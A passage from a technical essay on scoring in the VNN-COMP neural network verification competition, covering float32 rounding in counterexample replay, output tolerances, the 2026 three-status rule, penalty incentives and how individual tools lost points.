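| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 |

Each tool has the same total in both versions. The organizers apparently accepted the previously rejected counterexamples of three tools and rejected all of NeuralSAT's. This changed the top scorer from Marabou, with 30 points in the early version, to α,β-CROWN, with 420 in the final one.

Neither paper attributes the wrong results to Sign units. Postovan and Eraşcu called the results surprising and were still looking for the cause. The organizers' decision to ignore submitted outputs may explain why some penalties disappeared, because a flipped Sign unit would make a tool's outputs differ from those of ONNX Runtime. But misreading the network would also make the outputs differ, and there is no documented dispute in which rounding at a Sign unit decided the outcome.

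Someone can also design a network without any jumps that magnifies rounding errors. Slides by the automotive supplier Continental (2026) describe networks with hidden behavior that appears only in certain computing environments. One building block computes 16777216 + 1 − 16777216, which gives 1 in float64 and 0 in float32. Later layers can multiply this difference by any amount, so a tool using float64 and a replay using float32 could classify the same input differently.

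### Producing a counterexample that survives the replay

A tool can avoid most of these failures by performing the organizers' check itself before it answers. The following pseudocode is a suggested procedure, not the code of any entrant:

```
try_to_submit(x):
    round x to float32 values inside the allowed ranges
    write x to the file with 9 significant digits
    x = values read back from the file
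    if x breaks an input constraint:
        return KEEP_SEARCHING
    y = outputs of the network on x in the reference environment
    if margin(y) > expected_error:
        return SAT
    return KEEP_SEARCHING

if the time runs out first: answer UNKNOWN
```

A tool that runs the network before rounding the input has tested a different input from the one it submits. Rounding toward the inside of the range avoids the problem with bounds described in the previous section.

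Nine significant decimal digits are enough to recover any float32 number exactly, and float64 needs 17. Many programming languages print only six by default. For example, the float32 number 0.450000018 is printed as 0.45, which the checker then reads as 0.449999988, the next float32 number down. Reading the file back catches this rounding error, as well as mistakes in the order or notation of the values.

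Teams can easily reproduce the 2026 reference environment because they know the software versions and choose the machine type themselves. A tool that runs the same version of ONNX Runtime with the same settings on the same type of CPU should normally get the same output as the organizers. The required margin then mainly protects against settings the team has guessed wrong.

A tool can estimate the expected error by running the input several ways, for example on the CPU and the GPU, in float32 and float64, and alone and in a batch. The largest difference between the outputs, multiplied by a safety factor, is a reasonable estimate. If the candidate's margin is smaller than this estimate, the tool can maximize the margin by continuing the gradient attack from the same point or by solving a linear program. Neither method helps on the SAT ReLU benchmark, where the margin is always 0, so there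 the tool should round the inputs to 0 and 1 and rely on the replay.

When the margin is small and no time is left, the best answer depends on the probability p that the organizers will accept the counterexample. Submitting it has an expected score of 10p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than 93.75%. Below that, "unknown" is the better answer. The 2026 tolerance makes a borderline counterexample much safer to submit, unless the network contains Sign units or something similar.

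None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the 2026 report mentions a final replay in ONNX Runtime, a minimum margin or a rule for answering "unknown" in borderline cases. The descriptions are short, so some tools may do these things anyway. nnenum uses ONNX Runtime to process a network's linear layers. ACT compares sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds, but it does this to find bugs in the bounds. Whatever their methods, Vibecheck, PyRAT, n2v, Bright and NNV together gave more than 5,200 sat answers on the main track in 2026, and the organizers counted none of their results as incorrect.

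### Counterexamples that hold on every machine

A counterexample that passes the replay in one environment may not hold in another. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that are robust across hardware, but the 2026 rules do not require this robustness. Ladner and colleagues say that the fixed environment makes the result reproducible for the competition, but that counterexamples extremely close to the boundary may still get a different result in another environment.

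A proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs on a real machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this problem affects all the leading verifiers its authors know of, and that bounding a real machine's output takes much more computation than bounding the output under exact arithmetic.

One way to handle rounding is to compute a lower and an upper limit for every number, and always round the lower limit down and the upper limit up. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* takes this approach. If a tool does this for a single input and both limits of the output lie in the violating region, the counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic. It may still fail on a real machine, as an example from Continental's slides shows. The numbers are in float64, and 2^53 is 9007199254740992:

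| Order of addition | Computed result | Lower and upper limits |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 and 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 and 2^53 + 2 |

A tool that adds the small numbers first gets bounds that contain only the exact answer, 2^53 + 2, but a machine that adds from left to right gets 2^53, which is outside those bounds. Continental's slides list an algorithm for handling differences in the order of addition as upcoming work.

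For a single counterexample, a simpler solution is to use the worst-case limit on the rounding error in a sum, which covers every order of addition. A tool can apply this limit layer by layer to the submitted input and add up the possible errors. If the margin exceeds the total, the counterexample holds on any machine that uses ordinary float32 arithmetic and computes the sums directly. TF32 and the Winograd method would need their own limits. The check takes little more work than running the network a few times, because the difficulty that *No Soundness in the Real World* describes comes from having to cover a whole range of inputs. However, the measurements by Yao and colleagues suggest that this test would reject many counterexamples that work on every machine in practice.

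## Choosing a tolerance

Rounding can make a counterexample fail the replay even though the tool that found it made no mistake. The organizers can allow for this with a tolerance, but they have to decide which constraints a counterexample may violate and by how much. Tools lose points to rounding if the tolerance is too small, but if it is too large, the organizers accept counterexamples to properties that hold.

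### How a tolerance changes the problem

Take a network with one input and one output that computes f(x) = 2x, and the following specification:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.00005))
```

The input is at most 1, so the output is at most 2 and cannot reach 2.00005. The right answer is unsat, although the property holds by only 0.00005. Suppose two tools answer sat anyway, one with the input 1 and the other with 1.0001. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the result depends on which constraints it applies to:

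| Tolerance applies to | x = 1 (output 2) | x = 1.0001 (output 2.0002) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | rejected | rejected |
| outputs only | accepted | rejected |
| inputs only | rejected | accepted |
| both | accepted | accepted |

An input tolerance widens the allowed range to between −0.0001 and 1.0001. The wider range contains real violations, because any x of at least 1.000025 gives an output of at least 2.00005. The organizers would in effect be posing a different problem, for which the right answer is sat.

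Ladner and colleagues make this argument against the practice of earlier editions. If one tool proved the original property and another submitted a counterexample that met only the relaxed constraints, the organizers could in principle have had to count both answers as correct. The tool that correctly answered unsat could even have received the penalty for a wrong answer, because since 2022 a valid counterexample has settled any disagreement in favor of sat.

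An output tolerance also changes the problem. In the example, it lowers the threshold from 2.00005 to 1.99995, so the output at x = 1 exceeds it. An output tolerance shifts the threshold by the same amount for every network, but the effect of an input tolerance depends on how much the network amplifies changes in its input. An input tolerance of 0.0001 can move the output of f(x) = 2x by 0.0002, but it can move the output by 1 if a network amplifies small changes 10,000 times.

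The effect also grows with the number of inputs, because the tolerance applies to each input separately. Brix and colleagues describe a benchmark for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 150,528 input values. Some of its specifications allow only one of these values to change, but an input tolerance of 0.0001 would allow the other 150,527 to change as well. If each could shift the difference between two class scores by 0.000001, together they could shift it by about 0.15.

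Even when every input may change, the same tolerance matters more in some benchmarks than in others. The 2023 vision transformer benchmark lets each pixel value change by 1/255, or about 0.0039. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 widens that allowance by 2.6%. The traffic sign benchmark allows changes of 1 to 15, so the same tolerance widens the allowance by at most 0.01%.

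It also makes sense to treat inputs and outputs differently, because a tool chooses the input it submits but doesn't control how the organizers' machine rounds the outputs. The main exception is that rounding can push an input at the edge of its range slightly outside it, but for values up to 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 is more than 3,000 times larger than needed to allow for this.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

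The organizers also have to choose how to measure a miss. For an output y that has to reach a threshold T, the usual options are:

```
absolute:  y >= T - t
relative:  y >= T - r × |T|
combined:  y >= T - (t + r × |T|)
```

An absolute tolerance t is the same for every threshold, while a relative tolerance r grows with the size of the threshold. The competition's 2026 tolerance is absolute, with t = 0.0001. How generous this is depends on the size of the outputs:

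| Output | Tolerance as a share of the output | Gap between neighboring float32 numbers | Tolerance in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.0000000001 | about 860,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0000001 | about 840 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.000008 | about 13 |
| 1,500 | 0.000007% | 0.0001 | less than 1 |

The tolerance allows an error of 10% when the output is near 0.001, far more than ordinary rounding would cause. When the output is near 1,500, the tolerance is smaller than the gap between adjacent float32 numbers, so it may not allow even the smallest possible rounding difference.

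The competition's networks produce different kinds of output. In the 2023 benchmarks that Brix and colleagues describe, one network estimates the distance to a vehicle, another estimates the remaining life of a machine part, and a third calculates how far a power grid plan violates physical limits. An image classifier's scores have no unit. Multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every classification unchanged but can change the result of the check. In the toy problem from the earlier sections, the input (0.45, 0.34995) passes with tolerance because class 1 falls short by only 0.00005. If the network's last layer multiplied every score by 10, class 1 would fall short by 0.0005 and the organizers would reject the same input.

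The writer of a specification can cause the same effect by scaling a constraint. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows arithmetic in constraints, so a writer can require 10 × Y_1 ≥ 10 × Y_0 instead of the equivalent Y_1 ≥ Y_0. If the checker applies the tolerance to the inequality as written, Y_1 can then fall below Y_0 by only a tenth as much.

A relative tolerance avoids this dependence on scale, but it is 0 whenever the threshold is 0. The SAT ReLU benchmark has a threshold of 0, and some tolerance is especially useful there because all its valid counterexamples lie exactly on the boundary. Robustness specifications compare two scores and have no fixed threshold, so the organizers would have to set the tolerance relative to the scores themselves. Adding 1,000 to every score would then make the tolerance much larger without changing any classification.

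Neither kind of tolerance closely follows the actual rounding error, which also depends on the numbers inside the network. If those numbers are large, float32 can get even a small output wrong by 1, as the building block from Continental's slides showed. Estimating the error for each network and input would give a more precise tolerance, but one that takes more work to calculate and to explain to participants.

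A simpler improvement would be to let each benchmark's author set its tolerance. The author knows the scale of the outputs and how large a difference matters in the application, and the competition already lets authors choose the time limits.

### How large a tolerance has to be

A tolerance should be larger than the usual difference between a tool's own run and the replay. For the example layer in the previous section, the estimated error was between 0.0000002 and 0.000002. A tolerance of 0.000001 is within this range, so it would cover some differences and miss others. A tolerance of 0.0001 is 50 to 500 times larger than the estimated error, which leaves room for errors to build up over many layers.

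Even a tolerance of 0.0001 is too small for some numerical discrepancies. In the earlier TF32 example, the margin shifted by about 0.00017, so a counterexample with that shift passes only if the tool computed a violation of at least 0.00007. No sensible tolerance is large enough to cover the change in output when a Sign unit flips.

A tolerance also moves the cutoff between success and failure without making it gradual. In 2026, a tool can earn 10 points for an output that falls short by 0.00009 but loses 150 for one that falls short by 0.00011. Fewer counterexamples should fall near the new cutoff than near the old one, because a typical search stops just after it crosses the old one. This advantage would disappear if tools began to aim for the edge of the tolerance.

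### Tolerances from 2021 to 2026

| Edition | Tolerance on inputs | Tolerance on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | no replay | no replay |
| 2022 to 2024 | fixed, size not given in the 2022 and 2023 rules | fixed, size not given in the 2022 and 2023 rules |
| 2025 | results under 0 and 0.000001 | results under 0 and 0.000001 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The 2021 edition needed no tolerance because tools did not submit counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues write that the organizers of later editions allowed violations of the constraints within a fixed tolerance, but their paper does not give its size. The 2022 rules published by Müller and colleagues and the 2023 rules published by Brix and colleagues require a "valid" counterexample but do not mention a tolerance. Its value is presumably in the scoring scripts that the organizers put online with each year's results.

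The omission matters most for counterexamples near the boundary. A team that reads only the rules cannot tell whether it will gain 10 points or lose 150 for a counterexample that misses a constraint by 0.00001. The results also don't show how many of the accepted counterexamples met the original constraints.

In 2025, the organizers noticed that some counterexamples worked on only some machines, which drew attention to the size of the tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues report results for tolerances of zero and 0.000001, and 433 answers were correct under one and incorrect under the other.

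The output tolerance for 2026 is 0.0001, which is 100 times the 2025 value of 0.000001. Ladner and colleagues do not explain why they chose this number, but they could use a larger one because they also changed how a counterexample within the tolerance can affect other tools.

### The three statuses of 2026

In 2026 the organizers check the submitted input against the original input constraints with no tolerance. They then run the network and give the counterexample one of three statuses:

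| Status | Input | Replayed output | Points for the tool | Can it make another tool's unsat answer incorrect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORRECT | meets the constraints exactly | meets the constraints exactly | 10 | yes |
| CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | meets the constraints exactly | misses by at most 0.0001 | "full points" | no |
| INCORRECT | breaks a constraint, or the output fails | misses by more than 0.0001 | −150 | no |

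Earlier editions used the same test to decide whether to award points to a tool that answered sat and whether to penalize a tool that answered unsat. The 2026 rule separates these decisions, so a nearly valid counterexample protects the tool that submitted it without penalizing a tool that answered unsat.

Ladner and colleagues describe the points for CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE inconsistently. They write that only exact counterexamples received the "regular score" for a correct sat answer, but also that counterexamples within the tolerance received "full points", which they explain in parentheses as not being penalized as incorrect. "Full points" most naturally means 10 points, the same as for an exact counterexample. The explanation in parentheses would also fit a score of 0, the same as for "unknown".

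The examples here assume 10 points. Under either reading, a tool whose counterexample misses by less than 0.0001 avoids the 150-point penalty, but awarding 0 points would remove one of the rule's main weaknesses.

### Remaining problems with the 2026 rule

In the example of f(x) = 2x, the organizers now reject x = 1.0001 because it lies outside the allowed range. They accept x = 1 within tolerance because its output of 2 is only 0.00005 short of the threshold. A tool that proves the property also keeps its 10 points, so sat and unsat both earn points on the same instance, although only unsat is right.

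This double credit is less harmful than a penalty for a correct proof, but it distorts the comparison. The proof may have taken minutes, while the other tool only had to try the upper end of the range. A tool could exploit the rule by searching for the input that comes closest to a violation and submitting it whenever the shortfall is below 0.0001. This works only when the property holds by that small a margin, which should be rare if the outputs are around 100 but could be common if they are around 0.001.

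If CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE earned 0 points, the double credit would disappear, but a tool that found a genuine violation would get nothing if rounding pushed the replayed output just below the threshold. The replay cannot distinguish such a violation from a near miss, so the organizers have to accept one of these errors as long as they rely on the replay alone.

The rule can also leave a wrong unsat answer unpenalized. In the toy problem, the input (0.49, 0.39) is a violation in exact arithmetic but narrowly fails the float32 replay. It gets CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, so it cannot count against a tool that wrongly answered unsat. That tool loses points only if someone submits a clearer counterexample. One is easy to find in the toy problem, where (0.4, 0.4) has a margin of 0.1. The SAT ReLU benchmark has no clearer counterexamples, so a tool has to hit the boundary exactly to expose a wrong answer.

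Finally, the rule removes wrong penalties caused by the tolerance but not those caused by rounding in the replay. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 0.1, the input may range from 0 to 3, and any output of at least 0.30000001 is a violation. The network file stores 0.1 in float32 as about 0.1000000015, so the largest possible output in exact arithmetic is about 0.3000000045, and the right answer is unsat. But when the replay multiplies 3 by the stored number in float32, it rounds the product to about 0.3000000119, which is above the threshold. The counterexample x = 3 gets the status CORRECT, and a tool that proved the property in exact arithmetic loses 150 points.

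The fairness of this penalty depends on whether the specification describes the network as it runs in float32 or as a function on the real numbers. The network does produce a violating output in float32, so a tool that accounts for rounding should not answer unsat. But unsat is the correct answer for a tool that analyzes the real-valued function.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference output is itself rounded, and that fixing the software and the tolerance "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. They defend the rule as a compromise that avoids penalizing small differences in how the network runs, without letting the tolerance enlarge the set of allowed inputs or turn an unsat problem into a valid sat result.

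That defense holds for the penalties, which are the largest amounts in the scoring. It is weaker for the points, because a counterexample that passes only because of the tolerance can still earn the same 10 points as a real one.

### Evaluating the network exactly

The organizers could instead evaluate the network at the submitted input without rounding. This is far easier than verifying the property because it involves one input rather than a whole range.

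Every float32 number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two. Sums and products of such numbers have the same form, so a program that stores enough digits can calculate them exactly. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, needs no rounding, and neither does picking the largest of several numbers. A program can therefore exactly evaluate networks like those in ACAS Xu, which consist only of fully connected layers and ReLU.

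The time the calculation takes depends on the size of the network. Each multiplication by a weight can add 24 binary digits to a number, and adding numbers of very different sizes can require more digits. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and a few layers, so the calculation should take well under a second. VGGNet-16 needs about 15 billion multiplications for one image. If each took a tenth of a microsecond with the longer numbers, the check would take about 25 minutes on one processor core.

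Exact evaluation does not work for every network. Batch normalization usually involves a square root, and the power-grid benchmark uses sines and cosines. These functions generally produce numbers with infinitely many digits, so a program has to round them.

Interval arithmetic, the method of lower and upper limits from the previous section, can handle these operations. For a single input, the limits start out equal and move apart only because of rounding. If they are too far apart to decide whether the output is a violation, the program can repeat the calculation with more digits:

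```
check_with_intervals(network, specification, x):
    for digits in 24, 53, 106, 212, 424:
        limits = lower and upper limits of the outputs on x
        if all outputs within the limits are violations:
            return VIOLATION
        if no output within the limits is a violation:
            return NO_VIOLATION
    return UNDECIDED
```

The pseudocode sketches a possible procedure and is not part of the competition. Applied to the network that multiplies its input by 0.1, with x = 3 and a threshold of 0.30000001, it would work as follows:

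| Method | Output | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary float32 replay | 0.3000000119 | yes |
| intervals with 24 digits | between 0.2999999821 and 0.3000000119 | undecided |
| intervals with 53 digits | 0.3000000045 | no |

The 24 bits of precision in float32 are too few to decide the case. With float64's 53 bits, the product fits without rounding and the two limits coincide. The procedure would also reject x = 1 in the f(x) = 2x example, so only the unsat answer would earn points.

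More digits may not help if the output lies exactly on the threshold. Unless the calculation needs no rounding, the lower limit will stay slightly below the threshold and the upper limit slightly above it. In such cases, the organizers would need to compute the output exactly or have a rule for undecided results.

Exact and interval evaluation give answers that do not depend on the machine, but they treat the network as a function on the real numbers. An exact check would therefore accept the input (0.49, 0.39), even though a network with float32 inputs could never receive it, because float32 cannot represent either number. The check would also reject x = 3 for the network that multiplies by 0.1, even though the float32 network outputs a violating number.

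The organizers could choose the check based on the variable types in VNN-LIB 2.0, using exact or interval evaluation for real variables and ONNX Runtime, still in a fixed environment, for float32 variables.

The largest practical obstacle is probably writing the interval evaluator's software. ONNX Runtime already executes all the competition's networks, but an interval evaluator would need its own version of every operation they use. Because ONNX lacks a formal semantics, the evaluator's developers would also have to settle some details of these operations themselves. The organizers could limit this slower check to counterexamples whose replayed output lies within 0.0001 of the threshold on either side, or whose network contains discontinuous operations such as Sign.

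## Resolving contradictory answers and applying the penalty

The organizers can replay a counterexample but not an unsat answer, and they usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they need a rule for contradictory answers.

### The burden of proof

A tool that answers sat must support its answer with a valid counterexample, according to the rule that Müller and colleagues published in 2022 and Ladner and colleagues repeat for 2026. If there is a valid counterexample, every unsat answer on that instance is incorrect. If there is none, the sat answers are incorrect and the unsat answers stand.

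The following pseudocode, reconstructed from the rules, adds the point values and the 2026 statuses:

```
score(instance):
    refuted = some tool's counterexample is CORRECT
    for each tool:
        if it answered sat:
            10 if its counterexample is CORRECT
                  or CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE, else -150
        if it answered unsat:
            -150 if refuted, else 10
        otherwise:
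            0
```

Suppose that four tools work on the toy problem from the earlier sections, where the property is violated:

| Tool | Answer | Points | Points if tool A had not entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sat, with the input (0.45, 0.38) | 10 | – |
| B | sat, with the input (0.45, 0.34) | −150 | −150 |
| C | unsat | −150 | 10 |
| D | unknown | 0 | 0 |

Tool B correctly reports that a violation exists, but its counterexample falls 0.01 short of one, so it loses as many points as tool C. Without tool A, C would earn full points for its wrong answer, and B would still lose 150.

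The written rule covers only disagreements, but the organizers also penalize a sat answer without a valid counterexample when no other tool disputes it. For example, on instance 55 of the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark, Agate received a penalty for its invalid counterexample even though all twelve other tools found a violation.

In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN lost points for a correct answer. It answered sat on one instance of Cifar Biasfield, an image benchmark, and the property was violated. But the team supplied the counterexample only after the competition, so the organizers counted the answer as incorrect, which carried a penalty of 100 points at the time. If another tool answered unsat on that instance, it would have kept 10 points for a wrong answer.

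The organizers could hardly have accepted the late file, even if the decision looks harsh. If teams could submit evidence after the results were out, they could search for far longer than the time limit allowed and focus on the instances where they knew they needed a counterexample.

### Settling conflicts without counterexamples

Before tools had to submit counterexamples, the organizers judged conflicts by comparing the tools' answers. Besides majority voting, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) considers a method called "odd one out", which counts a tool as wrong only if it alone disagrees with the rest and ignores all other conflicts. VNN-COMP's published scoring script has a setting to use majority voting, use "odd one out", or ignore every conflict.

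The table compares the three settings with the current rule for the case where the property is violated and at least one tool that answered sat has a valid counterexample.

| Answers on the instance | Voting | Odd one out | Ignore | Rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unsat, 1 sat | sat is wrong | sat is wrong | no score | unsat is wrong |
| 3 unsat, 2 sat | sat is wrong | no score | no score | unsat is wrong |
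| 1 unsat, 1 sat | no score | no score | no score | unsat is wrong |
| 1 unsat, 3 sat | unsat is wrong | unsat is wrong | no score | unsat is wrong |

Bak and colleagues acknowledge that both voting and "odd one out" can penalize a tool for a correct answer, so they proposed a standard counterexample format for later editions.

The benchmark results in the 2021 report use the "odd one out" method. The choice of method usually changed the scores only slightly, but third place depended on it and on how the organizers subtracted each tool's startup time. In one version of the ranking, OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1. The organizers gave both tools third place.

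The largest group of conflicts that year was on Verivital, a benchmark of 60 instances that uses handwritten-digit classifiers. α,β-CROWN reported that 53 properties hold and 7 are violated. Marabou matched it on 27 of the 53 and all of the 7, and received 26 penalties, so it must have reported violations on the other 26. NNV matched it on all 53 but apparently received 7 penalties, which means it reported that the 7 violated properties hold.

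| Tool | Points for correct answers | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 340 | 26 × 100 | −2,260 |
| NNV | 530, plus 2 for speed | 7 × 100 | −168 |

The 26 violations Marabou reported were probably false alarms, since several tools with different methods had proved most of the properties. But a single valid counterexample from Marabou would have shown that all of those tools were wrong on that instance. Under the current rule, the organizers would have replayed the 26 counterexample files to determine whether the violations were real.

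### How the point values changed

| Edition | Correct unsat | Correct sat | Incorrect | Bonus for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 10, or 1 if easy to find | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2022 | 10 | 10 | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second |
| 2023 to 2026 | 10 | 10 | −150 | none in 2026 |

In 2021, a counterexample was worth only 1 point if random tests or a simple attack had also found one. An entry in the results called "randgen", apparently those random tests, found 28 of the 47 violations in ACAS Xu and received 28 points. Since 2022, every valid counterexample has earned 10 points, so a tool that only runs a simple attack can now collect a large share of the points for sat answers.

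### When an answer is worth the risk

The earlier calculation for a borderline counterexample applies to any answer. If an answer gains G points when the organizers judge it correct and loses L when they judge it incorrect, it beats "unknown" on average only if the probability p of a correct judgment is greater than L / (G + L). The required probability under the different rules is:

| Answer | Gain | Loss | Probability needed |
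|---|---|---|---|
| easy counterexample, 2021 | 1 | 100 | 99.0% |
| ordinary answer, 2021 and 2022 | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |
| fastest ordinary answer, 2021 and 2022 | 12 | 100 | 89.3% |
| any answer since 2023 | 10 | 150 | 93.75% |

Increasing the penalty from 100 to 150 therefore raised the required probability by less than three percentage points. The highest error rate a tool can have without losing points on average fell from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 16.

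For a sat answer, p is the probability that the counterexample passes the replay. For an unsat answer, p also depends on the other tools. The organizers judge an unsat answer incorrect only if a violation exists and somebody submits a valid counterexample. If v is the probability that a violation exists and f is the probability that another tool finds it, the answer pays on average as long as

```
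v × f < 6.25%
```

| Chance that another tool finds an existing violation | Unsat pays if the chance of a violation is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 62.5% |
| 6.25% or less | 100% |

On an easy instance, where other tools would almost certainly find any violation, a tool should answer unsat only if that answer is nearly certain to be right. On a hard one, answering unsat can raise the tool's expected score even if a violation is more likely than not. The penalty is therefore the weakest deterrent on the instances where a wrong proof would be hardest to notice. The organizers would have to raise the penalty to about 1,590 points to require the same certainty at f = 10% as the current penalty requires at f = 100%.

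Most entrants are research tools whose developers want to publish sound results, and a verifier does not normally calculate the probability that its own proof is wrong. The calculation matters more for borderline design decisions, such as whether to trust bounds that exclude a violation by less than the likely rounding error.

### From points to the ranking

A tool's score on a benchmark is its percentage of the best tool's points, with a floor at zero:

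```
benchmark score = 100 × max(0, points) / best tool's points
```

Because the overall score is the sum of these percentages, every benchmark counts equally, whether it has 12 instances or 1,080, but a single mistake does not. These are the costs for a few of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Best tool's points | Cost of one error in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 10,800 | 1.4 |
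| ACAS Xu | 186 | 1,860 | 8.1 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 1,000 | 15.0 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 530 | 28.3 |
| Cersyve | 12 | 120 | everything the tool earned there |

On Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, one error wipes out even a result with eleven correct answers.

The winner of 2026 lost points in this way on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers, 14 unsat and 45 sat, for 590 points. Its answer on the remaining instance was incorrect, which reduced the total to 440. Vibecheck had only 53 correct answers but no penalties, so it became the best tool on the benchmark with 530 points:

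| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Score | Score if α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 440 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 53 | 0 | 530 | 100.0 | 89.8 |
| PyRAT | 21 | 0 | 210 | 39.6 | 35.6 |

α,β-CROWN lost 17 points because of the error. Its competitors' scores rose because the error also lowered the total that the organizers divide by. α,β-CROWN still won the competition, but by 65.4 points instead of about 93.

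Because of the floor, a tool cannot lose more on a benchmark than it has earned there, which prevents a single bug from wiping out its scores from every other benchmark. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT had −3,270 points and Agate had −97,530, and both received a score of 0. Without the floor, Agate's score there would have been about −903.

But the floor also removes the deterrent for a tool with few points to lose. A tool with no correct answers on a benchmark can submit one guess and keep the points if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the total is −150 and the score is still 0. The 93.75% requirement applies only to tools whose totals stay positive.

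An extreme case is a program that answers unsat on every instance without looking at the network. On most of the 24 main benchmarks in 2026, other tools found so many violations that this program would have had a negative total. On a few they found almost none:

| Benchmark | Instances | Violations that other tools found | Points for always answering unsat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | 194 | 0 | 1,940 | 100.0 |
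| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 0 | 180 | 100.0 |
| vision transformer | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 100.0 |
| YOLO | 72 | 0 | 720 | 100.0 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 1 | 440 | 73.3 |

These five scores add up to 473.3. In the actual ranking, nnenum came eleventh with 489.3 points and SobolBox twelfth with 450.8, so the program would have finished between them. If negative totals counted, it would have finished far below zero, since it would have lost about 881 points on safeNLP alone. Much of the problem comes from benchmarks on which no tool finds a violation, because the penalty cannot deter anyone there. A lower limit of, for example, −100 points per benchmark would discourage this strategy while still limiting how many points a tool could lose because of a bug.

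### The penalties of 2026

Eight of the thirteen ranked tools had at least one incorrect result on the main track. Agate had 955, nearly all of the total, and the table shows the other seven. The last column compares each tool's score with the score it would have had by answering "unknown" in those cases, with the other tools' results unchanged.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where | Loss in the overall score |
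|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | 140.1 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware detection 2, ACAS Xu 1, Cersyve 1 | 128.1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | 65.0 |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | 114.5 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | 95.0 |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | 15.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | 17.0 |

A tool's error count is a poor guide to how many points it loses. SobolBox lost 95 points through two errors on a benchmark with 21 instances, more than NeuralSAT lost through 86 errors on safeNLP.

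Penalties moved NeuralSAT from third place to fourth. It scored 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT's 1,813.6. If it had answered "unknown" in place of its 94 incorrect results, it would have scored about 1,866. It solved 89% of safeNLP but received no points for it. Its 963 correct answers there offset only 64 errors, so the remaining 21 or so didn't affect its score.

### Invalid counterexamples or wrong proofs

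A verifier can be penalized for a refuted unsat answer or an invalid counterexample. A refuted unsat answer means that the verifier claimed to have proved a false property, which would be dangerous in a real application. An invalid counterexample may be a false alarm, but the violation may also be real, with the counterexample rejected because of a rounding difference or a badly written file.

Ladner and colleagues count both together under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)". They also publish a long table of individual instances, which marks each penalty with a cross next to the result that the organizers accepted. The table does not include the answer that the penalized tool gave, so it separates the two cases only partly:

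| Accepted result | Possible reasons for a cross |
|---|---|
| unsat | the tool answered sat without a valid counterexample |
| sat | the tool answered unsat and another tool refuted it, or the tool answered sat without a valid counterexample |

ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu belong in the first row. At least six other tools proved the property on each of those instances, so ACT probably reported violations that do not exist.

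For several other penalties, the totals show that the accepted result was sat. The distribution shift benchmark has 64 properties that hold and 8 that are violated. ACT correctly answered unsat on all 64, so its seven errors must be on violated properties. The same reasoning applies to CORA's error on SAT ReLU and to both of SobolBox's errors. SobolBox is not sound, so a refuted unsat answer from it would not be surprising, but the totals cannot confirm one.

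The safeNLP benchmark accounts for 140 of the 180 penalties in the table. It has two small networks that classify sentences, each with one hidden layer of 128 units. The property requires every point in a box around a sentence's numerical encoding to get the right class. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 instances, 418 with unsat and 662 with sat. NeuralSAT correctly answered unsat on 390 of the 418 unsat instances, so at most 28 of its 86 errors are on those instances and at least 58 are on violated ones. On instances 44 to 199, all of the crosses for NeuralSAT and nnenum are on violated instances.

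SuperSimple's basic gradient search found all 662 violations, many in little more than a tenth of a second. It would be odd for NeuralSAT and nnenum, both established verifiers, to miss dozens of such easy violations and also claim to prove that none existed, so invalid counterexamples seem a likelier reason for their penalties. The stricter input test of 2026 could be responsible, because both tools use linear programming, whose solutions often lie on the edge of the allowed range. However, n2v also uses linear programming and had no penalties on safeNLP. A bug in how NeuralSAT and nnenum read the specification or write the counterexample file would fit the numbers equally well.

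The raw result files should settle the question. The 2021 files recorded each tool's own answer. The organizers have also published the 2026 files, and if those have a similar format, anyone can separate the two kinds of error with a short script:

```
for each penalized result:
    if the tool's own answer is unsat:
        count as REFUTED_PROOF
    if the tool's own answer is sat:
        count as INVALID_OR_MISSING_COUNTEREXAMPLE
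```

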